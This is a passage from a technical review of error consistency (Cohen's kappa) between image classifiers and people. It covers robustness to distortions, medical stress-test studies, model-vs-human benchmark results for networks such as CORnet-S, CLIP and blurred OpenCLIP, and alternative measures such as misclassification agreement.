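The erratic model is an extreme case. Photographs that are hard when clean usually stay hard when blurred, so most real models with these accuracies are probably closer to the steady one. For a model that is 95% and 93% accurate, kappa falls below the fragile model's 0.146 only if the model still misclassifies fewer than 12 of its 50 original errors after blurring. The ranking can still be wrong in less extreme cases, because a fragile model's kappa depends mostly on its low ceiling, while a robust model's kappa depends on what happens to a few dozen images.

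### Reporting lost and recovered answers

The two shares at the bottom of the table are easier to interpret than kappa. The share of right answers lost is the chance that distortion turns a right answer into a wrong one. The share of wrong answers recovered is the chance that distortion corrects a mistake. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the number of answers lost and the number recovered. The erratic model loses 65 answers and recovers 45, while the steady model loses 25 and recovers 5, so accuracy drops by two percentage points for both.

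Standard robustness scores don't reflect this difference because they use only error rates. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes two of them. The mean corruption error compares a model's errors on distorted images with those of a baseline model, separately for each kind of distortion, and then averages the results. The relative corruption error does the same with the increase in errors from clean to distorted images. The erratic and steady models would get identical scores on both, which is appropriate for measuring robustness alone.

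The two shares also determine kappa once the accuracies are known:

```
kappa = f × (1 − lost − recovered)

lost       share of right clean answers that distortion spoils
recovered  share of wrong clean answers that distortion corrects
f          the mismatch factor, with the clean answers as the reference
```

The expression in brackets is the copy probability of Klein and colleagues, applied to one model. For the fragile model, it is 0.63. The model's answers on the blurred images look as if it had carried over 63% of its clean answers and got all the others wrong. Because the model's accuracies on clean and blurred images are so different, f is only 0.23, and multiplying it by the copy probability gives the kappa of 0.146. The copy probability is 0.03 for the erratic model and 0.87 for the steady one. It measures how well a model's answers on clean images predict its answers on distorted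 ones, but it doesn't rank the models by robustness either.

Publishing the four counts themselves is best because the share of errors recovered often rests on very few images. A model with 95% accuracy makes only 50 errors on 1,000 clean photographs. If it classifies five of those correctly after distortion, the share recovered is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. Recovered answers also aren't always improvements. If the answer key mislabels a cat as a dog, a model that classifies the photograph as a cat when it is clean and as a dog when it is blurred appears to have recovered.

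### What medical studies have reported

The closest published example is a skin cancer study by Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*. The researchers trained networks to tell melanomas from ordinary moles, then compared the networks' answers on original photographs with their answers on copies altered by rotation, horizontal flipping, and changes in brightness and contrast. They sorted the lesions into four groups: consistently correct, consistently wrong, correct on the original but wrong on an altered copy, and the reverse.

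In one test set, the model classified 16 of 101 lesions inconsistently. Across all test sets, the share ranged from 6.5% to 22%. These shares are high for changes as minor as rotating a photograph, especially since the model was about as accurate as dermatologists.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the lost and recovered shares above. A lesion went into one of the "changed" groups if the model's answer changed on at least one altered copy, so testing more alterations can only increase the percentages. If ten alterations each changed the answers for a random 2% of lesions, about 18% of lesions would change at least once. In practice, the same lesions often changed under several alterations, so there was more overlap than random changes would produce.

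The model's melanoma probabilities also changed very little, by a median of 0.014. For the test set of 101 lesions, the researchers counted any probability above 20.9% as a melanoma, a threshold chosen to match the sensitivity of dermatologists. A lesion that moved from 20% to 22% therefore counted as a changed answer, while one that moved from 40% to 90% did not. Any measure based on whether answers are right or wrong ignores the size of the change in this way.

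Young and colleagues could also compare the artificial alterations with ordinary variation between photographs, because clinics often photograph a lesion several times in one visit. In the same test set, the model gave inconsistent answers for 24 of the 79 lesions with repeated photographs. Ordinary variation thus changed the model's answer at least as often as the artificial alterations did, although the repeated photographs could differ in angle and magnification.

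Other medical studies report only part of the table. *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* blurred microscope images of tissue at 16 levels. At the two mildest levels, which pathologists still found tolerable, the model missed 372 and 2,476 of 50,000 tumour patches. If it had detected all of these missed patches in the sharp images, then the blur caused the errors, and they increased quickly while the images were still acceptable to a person. We can't tell from missed tumours alone how many wrong answers the blur corrected.

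*A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* tested a classifier of retinal scans under noise, blur and changes in brightness. Its accuracy was 98.39% on clean scans and never changed by more than about 0.36 percentage points. These figures are good evidence of robustness, but they don't determine how many answers changed. If accuracy fell to 98.03%, between 0.36% and 3.58% of answers could have changed, and kappa could be anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.90.

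The study attributes slight gains under weak noise and mild brightness changes to a regularisation effect, in which small disturbances help the model generalise. That may be right, but a few scans near the boundary between two diagnoses could produce the same gains by chance. Counting the answers lost and recovered would help distinguish these explanations. Chance would be enough to explain six answers recovered and four lost under noise, but not 60 recovered and four lost.

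### Comparing two distortions at equal accuracy

Most of the problems with this comparison come from the model's answers on clean images, which contain few errors and are usually far more accurate than its answers on distorted images. Comparing the model's answers under two different distortions avoids both problems, provided that the model is equally accurate under each.

Suppose a model is right on 600 of 1,000 photographs with noise and on 600 of the same photographs with blur. It is right under both distortions on 480, wrong under both on 280, right only with noise on 120, and right only with blur on 120. It is therefore right under just one distortion on 240 photographs. If the errors were unrelated, 480 such photographs would be expected, so kappa is 1 − 240/480 = 0.5.

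This value is much easier to interpret than the earlier ones because the kappa ceiling is 1 and kappa equals the copy probability. Under blur, the model recognises 80% of the photographs it recognised under noise, but only 30% of those it missed under noise. It therefore fails on many of the same photographs under both distortions. Perhaps these show small or partly hidden objects, which could be checked by looking at the 280 photographs directly.

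Some of the overlap may not be caused by distortion. If the model got 50 of the 280 photographs wrong even when clean, those 50 alone would produce a kappa of about 0.08. Leaving them out reduces kappa from 0.50 to 0.46, so they explain little of the result in this example, though such photographs could explain much more with a less accurate model.

Matching the distortions by how good the images look is not enough. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* degraded X-rays of a wrist bone with blur, noise and compression, and measured how similar each degraded set was to the originals. Some sets had similar image quality scores, but the model's performance on them still differed. It is therefore better to match on the model's accuracy:

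1. Split the photographs into two halves and make copies of all of them at many levels of noise and blur.
2. On one half, find the level of each distortion at which the model is right 60% of the time.
3. On the other half, record the model's answers at those two levels and compute kappa.
4. Add a second version of the noise, with the same strength but a new random pattern, and compute kappa between the two noisy versions.

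Using separate halves keeps researchers from picking distortion levels that happen to give an interesting kappa. The last step provides a reference value, the kappa between two noise patterns. If that value is 0.8, a kappa of 0.5 between noise and blur shows that the type of distortion affects which photographs the model misclassifies. If it is also 0.5, switching from noise to blur changes the model's errors no more than switching to another noise pattern does.

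A fragile model will fall to 60% accuracy at a much weaker level of blur than a robust one. That level is itself a useful measure of robustness, while kappa shows whether different distortions make the model fail on the same photographs. When comparing models, researchers should report both, because equal accuracy doesn't show that the models were tested on images of very different quality.

### Kappa on predicted labels measures stability

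Kappa can also compare the labels themselves. Observed agreement is then the share of images that get the same label before and after distortion. Expected agreement comes from how often the model uses each label:

```
expected = Σ_k (share of clean answers that are k) × (share of distorted answers that are k)
```

This version measures stability, meaning how often the model gives the same answer for the clean and distorted copies of an image. It needs no correct labels, so it works on photographs that nobody has annotated, such as those from a camera already in use.

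Label kappa puts the three models in the table in the expected order. With 16 equally common labels, expected agreement is 1/16, or about 0.06. The fragile model's label kappa is between 0.57 and 0.63, depending on whether it repeats the same wrong labels. The erratic model's is 0.88, and the steady model's is between 0.92 and 0.97. The erratic model's right-or-wrong kappa on the same images is only 0.03 because chance agreement is very high for right-or-wrong answers, much higher than for 16 labels.

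But a stable model isn't necessarily a robust one. A network that labels every image "bottle" at two levels of strong noise never changes its answer between them, yet it is right only when the image shows a bottle. Label kappa is undefined in this case. A change of label may also correct an error.

Research on image distortions has long treated accuracy and stable predictions as separate properties. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy on distorted images and measures perturbation robustness by how stable a classifier's predictions are. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found a model that was more accurate than another on distorted images but less likely to keep the label it had given the clean image. The paper argues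 that such instability is a warning sign in deployment, where correct labels are hard to get.

The warning's usefulness remains doubtful. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy on distorted ones almost perfectly across 13 models, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The consistency of the models' predictions on clean data added nothing once accuracy was taken into account. Consistency was also worse than the models' own confidence at detecting errors on distorted images, scoring 0.737 against 0.815. Consistency did help with noisy images when the researchers had first fitted their method to labelled examples of noise. Blurring a noisy image was especially informative because blur removes some of the noise, so if the model's answer then changed, it had probably been reacting to the noise.

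Stability measures can also cover more than two versions of an image. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores how much a model's answers to a question about an image vary across five levels of distortion. The score is 0 if all five answers are the same and rises as they become more varied. With four answer options, three answers of A and two of B would score 0.64. The paper writes the average of these scores as κ, which is confusing because it isn't Cohen's kappa and a high value means instability.

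The paper notes that an image can be difficult without being unstable, since a model that answers wrongly at every level has an instability score of 0. But the score is 0 only if the model gives the same wrong answer each time. If it moves from one wrong answer to another, its instability score is high, although its right-or-wrong list doesn't change.

Some research on language models computes Cohen's kappa between two sets of labels from the same model. *The ICL Consistency Test* (2023) changes one feature of a prompt at a time, such as whether all the worked examples have the same label, and computes kappa between the model's answers before and after. It also reports how much each feature changes accuracy, since answers may change simply because the new prompt is better. Studies of images should likewise report accuracies alongside label kappa whenever correct labels are available.

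A model may also change its answer when the image has not changed. *Reliability of Machine and Human Examiners* twice gave a network the same X-ray recordings of people swallowing, and its kappa with itself was 1.00, as expected for a system with no randomness in its answers. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Gates for Multimodal Large Language Models in Dental Image Interpretation*, by contrast, a multimodal chatbot analysed the same dental images twice. It always gave the same answer about which side of the mouth a tooth was on, but with one prompt it repeated its answer about the tooth's relationship to nearby anatomy only 52.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.271. If such a model had a kappa of 0.27 between clean and blurred images, the blur might not have affected its consistency. Researchers should therefore run the clean images twice and use the kappa between the two runs as the baseline.

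### Where to find matching copies

The design needs clean and distorted versions of the same photograph, which model-vs-human almost certainly doesn't provide within its graded sets. For the 2018 study that supplied these sets, Geirhos and colleagues drew photographs without replacement and divided them among the distortion levels, so that no participant saw a photograph twice in an experiment, and neither did the networks. In an early version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues ran each network seven times because there weren't enough images for more runs without repeating one.

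As a result, the photographs at the easiest blur level are different from those at the stronger levels. Comparing results across these levels can show how much a model's average accuracy falls, but not which images it stops classifying correctly. Code that pairs the two lists of results by position will still return a kappa, but the value will be meaningless.

According to Geirhos's documentation in *Generalisation humans DNNs*, the file names in the 2018 data contain the distortion level and the photograph's ImageNet identifier. Anyone can therefore check for repeated photographs, since a repeated photograph would appear as one identifier with two levels. The same collection includes the distortion code, so researchers can make their own distorted copies of clean photographs, using the same types of noise or blur as the benchmark.

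ImageNet-C is more convenient for testing models. It contains all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs under 15 distortions at five levels each, so every distorted image has a clean original. It has no human answers, but this comparison doesn't require any.

Repeating the experiment with people is much harder because they remember what they have seen. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) dealt with this by showing the most distorted version of each image first. If a participant recognised it, the researchers assumed that they would also recognise every milder version. This saves many trials and is a sensible way to find the level at which an image becomes recognisable. But it assumes that there are no recovered answers, so kappa between two levels would always equal its ceiling, which depends only on the two accuracies.

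## What has been measured between models and people, and between models

People share more errors with one another than networks share with people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports an average kappa of 0.43 between people on the 17 image sets of model-vs-human. In the same paper, blurring the images before a network classified them raised the best kappa between a network and people from 0.31 to 0.37. Two networks trained on the same photographs often have a kappa above 0.5.

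Values from different image sets can't be compared directly. ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.068 with people on cue-conflict images in 2020 and 0.208 on the 17 sets in 2021. The second value is higher because it averages over many other kinds of image, on most of which ResNet-50 is far more accurate, and not because the network had become more human-like.

### The first results, from 2020

Geirhos and colleagues began with sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, the oldest of which was AlexNet, from 2012. Ten people classified 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 edge drawings and 160 silhouettes, but only two people classified the ordinary ImageNet photographs.

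On the cue-conflict images, kappa between two people averaged 0.331. At the participants' average accuracy of 77.5%, this means that when one person got an image wrong, another person also got it wrong about 48% of the time, compared with 22.5% across all images. Kappa between ResNet-50 and people was much lower, at 0.068, although with the network's poor accuracy it could not have exceeded about 0.12.

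The networks' consistency with one another surprised the researchers more. Networks were more consistent with each other than people were on all three kinds of altered image. Kappa was higher on average between networks from the same design family, such as two ResNets with different numbers of layers, but it was also very high between families. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. The paper gives this value with its results for edge drawings, where the two networks were right on 24% and 20% of the images. At those accuracies, a kappa of 0.793 means that exactly one of the two networks is right on only about 11 of the 160 drawings.

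Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this may make ensembles of these networks less effective than people would like. An ensemble combines several networks so that they can outvote one another's mistakes, which works best if they fail on different images.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently make more human-like errors. On cue-conflict images and edge drawings, ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in kappa between networks and people. It explained 25% on silhouettes, where more accurate networks were more consistent with people, and 21% on ordinary photographs, where they were less consistent.

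The silhouettes are probably the best test of the four. On cue-conflict images and edge drawings, the kappa ceilings were so low that an improvement would have been very hard to detect. The result for photographs is based on two people and very few errors. So the 2020 data are weaker evidence against progress than the two flat lines suggest.

### A brain-inspired network that behaves like ResNet-50

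CORnet-S is a network modelled on the ventral visual stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Unlike the sixteen standard networks, it is recurrent, so it passes some intermediate results through the same layers again. After testing hundreds of designs against Brain-Score, its developers called it "the current best model of the primate ventral visual stream" in 2019.

Geirhos and colleagues used the cue-conflict images to check whether it also made more human-like errors than an ordinary network:

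| Pair | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and people | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and people | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and people | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S's errors were no more consistent with people's errors than ResNet-50's were. AlexNet, which is seven years older than CORnet-S, scored slightly higher than both. The highest error consistency between CORnet-S and any person was lower than the lowest between any two people.

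CORnet-S's kappa of 0.711 with ResNet-50 is stronger evidence than its kappa of 0.066 with people. Low accuracy limited how consistent CORnet-S could have been with people, but CORnet-S and ResNet-50 were each right on 18% of the images, so their kappa could have taken almost any value up to 1. ResNet-50 was right on about 230 of the 1,280 images. A kappa of 0.711 means that CORnet-S was right on about 176 of those and on only about 55 of the other 1,050. The recurrent design therefore had little effect on which of these images the network recognised.

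Geirhos and colleagues conclude that recurrence does not necessarily lead to different behaviour. That seems right for these images, but recurrence had little chance to help in this experiment. The short viewing time and the mask kept people from making much use of feedback, and the paper cites evidence that recurrence is most useful for difficult images. A comparison with people who had more time would be a fairer test of the idea behind CORnet-S.

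The result also shows that a network can rank first on one measure of brain-likeness but be unremarkable on another. The developers built CORnet-S mainly to predict nerve cell activity, and it does this well. Across the standard networks, Geirhos and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between the Brain-Score measures and error consistency with people.

### 52 models on 17 image sets

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people on the 17 sets of model-vs-human to test whether newer training methods, newer designs or more data had brought networks closer to people. The next table shows some of their results, along with those for ViT-22B, a 22-billion-parameter network added later to the published list in *modelvshuman*. The values for people come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*.

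| Observer | Training images | Accuracy | Average kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsDis | 1 million | 47% | 0.138 |
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43% | 0.165 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L | 1 million | 71% | 0.222 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x1 | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| ViT-22B-384 | 4 billion | 80% | 0.258 |
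| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| People | | 72% | 0.43 |

By 2021 the best models matched or exceeded people in accuracy, but not in error consistency. Kappa between models and people rose by about 0.12 in the nine years from AlexNet to CLIP, but was still about 0.15 below kappa between people. ViT-22B didn't narrow this gap, although it was trained on ten times as many images as CLIP. A version of ViT-22B that takes larger images also scores 0.281.

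In a regression across the 52 models, training on more data than ImageNet was the clearest predictor of a higher kappa with people. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate all the patches to one another, also scored somewhat higher than convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. Together with the training method, these factors explained about half of the differences between models. There were clear exceptions to these trends. Noisy Student scored about as low as AlexNet, and the version of ViT-L trained on 14 million images scored 0.206, less than the version trained on one million.

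Learning without labels didn't help. The eight self-supervised networks, whose training signal comes from unlabelled photographs, scored between 0.138 and 0.180, all below ResNet-50. One might have expected an improvement, because people learn to recognise most objects without anyone labelling hundreds of examples for them.

Adversarial training had a more interesting effect. This method trains a network on images with small changes that are designed to fool it. The researchers tested five versions of ResNet-50, one without such changes and four with progressively stronger ones:

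| Strength of adversarial training | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Average kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 0.203 |
| 1 | 54.7% | 0.224 |
| 3 | 53.0% | 0.239 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 0.240 |

Kappa rose by about a third, even though the most strongly trained network was less accurate than the first one and its average accuracy was further from people's. A better match in accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the rise. A more likely explanation is that adversarial training made the networks rely more on shape, as the researchers found on the cue-conflict images.

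The first row of this table describes a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without adversarial training, just like the standard ResNet-50, which scores 0.208. The two differ by 0.03, which is 40% of the difference between the standard network and CLIP. Seemingly minor training details may therefore matter about as much as some of the changes researchers want to study. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, and Klein and colleagues found that it is so large that models close together in the ranking can't be told apart.

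### Why CLIP did best

CLIP differs from a standard network in its training data (400 million images instead of about one million), its training task (matching images with text from the web instead of sorting them into classes) and its architecture (a vision transformer). Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which of these differences mattered.

A large amount of data is probably not enough on its own to produce a high score, since Noisy Student learned from nearly as many images and has one of the lower scores. The comparison is imperfect because Noisy Student learned partly from labels generated by another network.

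Better labels don't seem to be the reason either. The researchers used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained two ResNet-50 networks from scratch, one on CLIP's top choice for each image and one on its full set of probabilities. Neither improved strongly on any of the benchmark's measures.

Training on images and text also did not explain the result by itself, since a version of CLIP that used a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer performed poorly on most of the distorted images. The researchers concluded that the combination of design and training method made the difference. That is plausible but hard to confirm with only one model of each kind.

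### Do networks share errors because they learn the same shortcuts?

The 2021 study also confirmed that networks make very similar errors, even if they differ in design and training method. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the training data causes this. Training photographs contain many shortcuts, which are rules that work on those photographs but fail elsewhere. For example, a network might learn to recognise boats by the water around them. Two networks trained on the same photographs may learn the same shortcuts and therefore fail on the same images.

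The researchers derived two predictions from this idea. The first is that changing the training data should make two networks differ more than changing the design does. They tested this by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with two other networks. One was VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs. The other was a second ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which contains ImageNet photographs altered to look like paintings.

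The second prediction is that flexible networks should learn the same shortcuts, while a network too restricted to use them should make different errors. To test this, the researchers compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and with BagNet-9, which can only combine evidence from tiny image patches, so it can't use an object's overall shape.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Painting style | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
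|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Second ResNet-50, with painting-style training images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions came true on all five sets. On average, kappa was 0.66 with a different design and 0.31 with different training data. It was 0.53 with the flexible transformer and 0.28 with the restricted BagNet-9. Two of the ten differences are small enough to be due to chance: 0.71 against 0.67 on only 160 silhouettes, and 0.48 against 0.44 on the cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues point to the cue-conflict difference and say the hypothesis may be wrong.

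Differences in accuracy may explain part of the effect. Stylized-ImageNet teaches a network to rely on shape, which should make it much more accurate on edge drawings than the standard ResNet-50, which was right on only 14% of them in 2020. If the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet were right on half of them, kappa could be at most 0.28. That is still well above the 0.10 in the table, but a kappa of 0.68 would be impossible. Kappa for BagNet-9 on silhouettes could be limited in a similar way, because silhouettes have no texture for it to use.

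The tests also don't show that the networks share shortcuts. Networks trained on the same photographs could instead share sensible features and the same gaps in what they could learn from those photographs. Either explanation would produce the pattern in the table. A more direct test would remove one known shortcut from the training photographs, such as the water around boats, and check whether the shared errors on boats disappear.

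Under either explanation, someone who wants a second network to catch the first one's mistakes should look for different training data before a different design. The second network must also be accurate enough to be useful. The kappas in the table come from altered images, so they may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

### New distortions in LAION-C

Networks trained on web images have already seen blur and noise, so Li and colleagues designed six stranger distortions for their 2025 benchmark, LAION-C. One rebuilds a photograph from small tiles of other photographs. The others shift strips of it sideways, redraw it as short vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small stickers cut from other images, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five levels, from one that barely affects recognition to one that makes it nearly impossible.

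Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people, who each classified 600 images. The best models matched the best people on three of the distortions and were far more accurate on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. At the strongest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models then rely on what is left of the background.

Li and colleagues give the range of kappa between models and people as 0 to 0.4 in the main text but 0.15 to 0.45 in the plot's caption. They note that the range is similar to the one from 2021 and conclude that newer models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

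This conclusion needs better evidence, because the experiment wasn't designed to measure error consistency well. Each person saw different images, so each image has only one human answer. The researchers combined the answers of all 19 people into one list and compared each model with it. With one answer per image, nobody can calculate how consistent people are with one another, so there is no human standard by which to judge a kappa of 0.4.

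If the single list covers all five levels, as the paper's description suggests, pooling also inflates kappa. Suppose a person and a model are both 95%, 80%, 60%, 35% and 10% accurate on the five levels, and their errors are unrelated within each level. Their kappa on the single list would be about 0.38, near the top of the published range. The similarity to the 2021 values, which are averages of separate kappas for each level, could therefore be a coincidence.

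### Networks become more human-like when their images are blurred

The first clear improvement on CLIP's score came from an image generator. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested generators such as Imagen, which produces pictures from text, on the model-vs-human images. To classify an image with a generator, researchers add noise to the image and check which label most helps the generator remove it. Imagen reached a kappa of 0.31 with people. On cue-conflict images, when it chose either the shape or the texture, it chose the shape 99% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

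This seemed to support an old idea that the brain recognises objects using an internal model of how images come about. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* offers a much simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. The researchers tested whether this step alone could make an ordinary classifier more human-like, using OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a public CLIP-type model, without retraining it.

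| Observer | Accuracy | Shape choices on cue-conflict images | Average kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 78% | 60% | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 71% | 99% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 and enlarged again | 75% | 91% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 72% | 96% | 0.37 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 73% | 95% | 0.38 |
| People | 72% | 96% | 0.43 |

Just shrinking the images raised OpenCLIP's kappa with people above Imagen's. A moderate blur raised it further, reducing the gap between OpenCLIP and people from 0.15 to 0.06, but stronger blur lowered kappa again. The same treatment also helped almost all the other networks the researchers tried.

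Their explanation is that blur gives the network roughly the information that people had. The eye's optics and early visual processing both weaken fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. To check this, the researchers built a filter from human contrast sensitivity measurements published in 1979, which show how well people detect fine and coarse patterns at different speeds. With this filter, OpenCLIP reached 0.365. This is the paper's most convincing result because the filter's shape came from an independent experiment, not from a search for the highest kappa.

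The learned filter is less convincing because the researchers measured kappa on the same images they used to fit it. They adjusted 12,544 numbers, using fewer than 12,000 images, to make OpenCLIP's right and wrong answers match people's. They took precautions against overfitting, but the kappa of 0.38 is still best read as an estimate of the most that filtering could achieve. The filter does support their main point in another way, since the adjustment could have kept fine detail but mostly removed it.

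Some of the improvement could come from accuracy, because blur lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. The paper reports that models of this type tend to be most consistent with people when their accuracy matches people's. But matching accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Imagen and the original CLIP are both about 71% accurate and their consistency with people is only 0.31 and 0.28.

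If the explanation is right, part of the gap that researchers had attributed to different ways of recognising objects came from differences in what each observer could see. The explanation would also fit the results for adversarial training, since robust networks tend to rely more on coarse structure. Training on blurred images seems to work less well than blurring the test images. According to the paper, networks that Jang and Tong trained on blurred images in 2024 stayed well below 0.2. Such training can help a network classify blurred images, which may change its errors in ways that people's errors don't change.

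Error consistency between people is 0.43 on the benchmark, so a model that reached 0.43 would be as consistent with people as a typical person is. The researchers calculated that a model could reach at most 0.674. A model could exceed 0.43 by giving the right answer on exactly those images that most people get right. It would then agree with each person more often than people agree with one another, because people also make individual mistakes.

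Brain-Score's kappas differ from those computed with *modelvshuman*, even for the same network, because Brain-Score adds a grey border to the benchmark's images, which effectively shrinks them.

Blur explains why Imagen did well, but training a model partly to generate images may also help. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the same benchmark to study models that combine generative and discriminative training in different proportions, and argues that an intermediate mix works best.

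### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are now far more widely used than classifiers, and researchers have begun to compare their errors with people's. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) calculated kappa on the cue-conflict images for pairs of observers, including these models, CLIP models, ImageNet networks and the ten people from the 2020 study.

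Here too, only answers that name the shape count as correct, so kappa with people depends heavily on whether the model's answers describe shapes or textures. The wording of the question could influence which of the two a vision-language model describes, so researchers should report the exact prompt next to each kappa.

*HumanVQA* (November 2026) compares people and models on ten benchmarks of questions about images. It uses a ratio of disagreements, corrected for each model's accuracy, so its values can't be compared with the kappas above. Its most useful result is that different families of models resembled people who answered under different viewing conditions. Six "question-agnostic" models shared errors mainly with people in one condition, while eleven strong models that generate their answers word by word shared errors mainly with people in another.

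This pattern varied with the task. The question-agnostic models shared many errors with people on questions about whether an object is present and how objects relate to each other, but few on another benchmark about spatial relations. As with the blur results, whether a model seems human-like depends partly on what the people in the experiment could see.

### On which images the gap has narrowed

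Progress is clearest on sketches, where Geirhos and colleagues found the first models that were more consistent with people than with standard networks. CLIP and the SWSL networks trained on 940 million images stood out, and the researchers describe the best values as nearly human.

The gap had also narrowed by 2021 on silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, the other four sets where accuracy predicted error consistency. People were still more accurate than most models on these sets. The gap remained large on the other twelve, which include noise, low contrast, rotation and false colour. The best models were already more accurate than people on those twelve, so higher accuracy could not be expected to narrow the gap.

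In the 2026 experiment by Athreya and Malladi on silhouettes, four of the models that were more accurate than people were also at least as consistent with people as people were with one another. With only 80 silhouettes, though, a few models could have reached that level by luck.

Blurring the images improved OpenCLIP across the benchmark's conditions, including some outside the five easier sets, but an average gap of 0.06 remains. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 and Imagen date from 2022, so their scores are weak evidence of how the multimodal models of late 2026 would do on the same images.

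## Measures that use more than right or wrong

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when one mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog and the other mistakes it for a car. It also ignores how strongly each model favoured its answer. The first model may have given "cat" almost as high a probability as "dog", while the second gave "cat" almost none.

Several measures use this extra information, but they also need more data than two lists of right and wrong answers.

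### Do both observers choose the same wrong label?

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, propose misclassification agreement. This is Cohen's kappa on the chosen labels, computed only from the images that both observers get wrong:

```
misclassification agreement = (same − chance) / (1 − chance)

same    share of these images that get the same wrong label from both
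chance  Σ_k (share of the first observer's answers that are k)
            × (share of the second observer's answers that are k)
```

In the earlier example with 1,000 images, both observers were wrong on the same 120. If they chose the same wrong label for 48 of these, and 12 matches would be expected by chance, misclassification agreement is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.33. If they matched on 12, it is 0. Error consistency is 0.316 in both cases.

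On 14 of the model-vs-human image sets, the two measures often disagreed. Some pairs of observers had high error consistency but rarely chose the same wrong label, mostly on heavily distorted images where both observers had low accuracy. Other pairs chose similar wrong labels but had very low error consistency, mostly where accuracy was high.

The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues found similar differences between distortions. People were about equally consistent with one another under mild noise and mild blur, but they agreed on the wrong label much more often under noise. Under strongly reduced contrast, people still failed on the same images but hardly ever gave the same wrong answer. Under mild distortion, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, often giving the same wrong label as a person when both failed, although their error consistency with people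 remained lower.

Misclassification agreement uses only the images that both observers get wrong, which are usually few. Two observers who are 95% accurate and make unrelated errors will both be wrong on only two or three images in 1,000. The measure also needs more than two categories, because two observers who are both wrong in a two-way choice always give the same answer.

Misclassification agreement can also be high because two observers tend to confuse the same categories. Suppose both miss the same 50 cats and 50 cars. Each calls 80% of the cats "dog" and the rest "bear", and 80% of the cars "truck" and the rest "boat". Even if one observer's answer to a particular photograph doesn't help predict the other's within each category, misclassification agreement will be about 0.52.

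### Do both observers confuse the same categories?

If the question is about categories rather than individual images, it is simpler to compare how each observer's errors are distributed. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* does this with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

```
distance = √[ (D(p, m) + D(q, m)) / 2 ]
D(p, m)  = Σ_i p_i × log(p_i / m_i)

p, q  each observer's errors of each type, as shares of all its errors
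m     the average of p and q
```

The paper defines error types in two ways. The class-wise distance has 16 types, one for each true category, so it compares which categories the observers tend to miss. The inter-class distance has 240 types, one for each combination of a true category and a wrong answer. If the cat photograph were the only image either model misclassified, their class-wise distance would be 0, because both missed a cat. Their inter-class distance would be 0.83, the maximum with natural logarithms.

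On cue-conflict images, vision transformers were closer to people than a ResNet was on the class-wise distance and on kappa, but the ResNet was closer on the inter-class distance. Which design seems "more human-like" can therefore depend on whether the measure takes into account which wrong labels were chosen.

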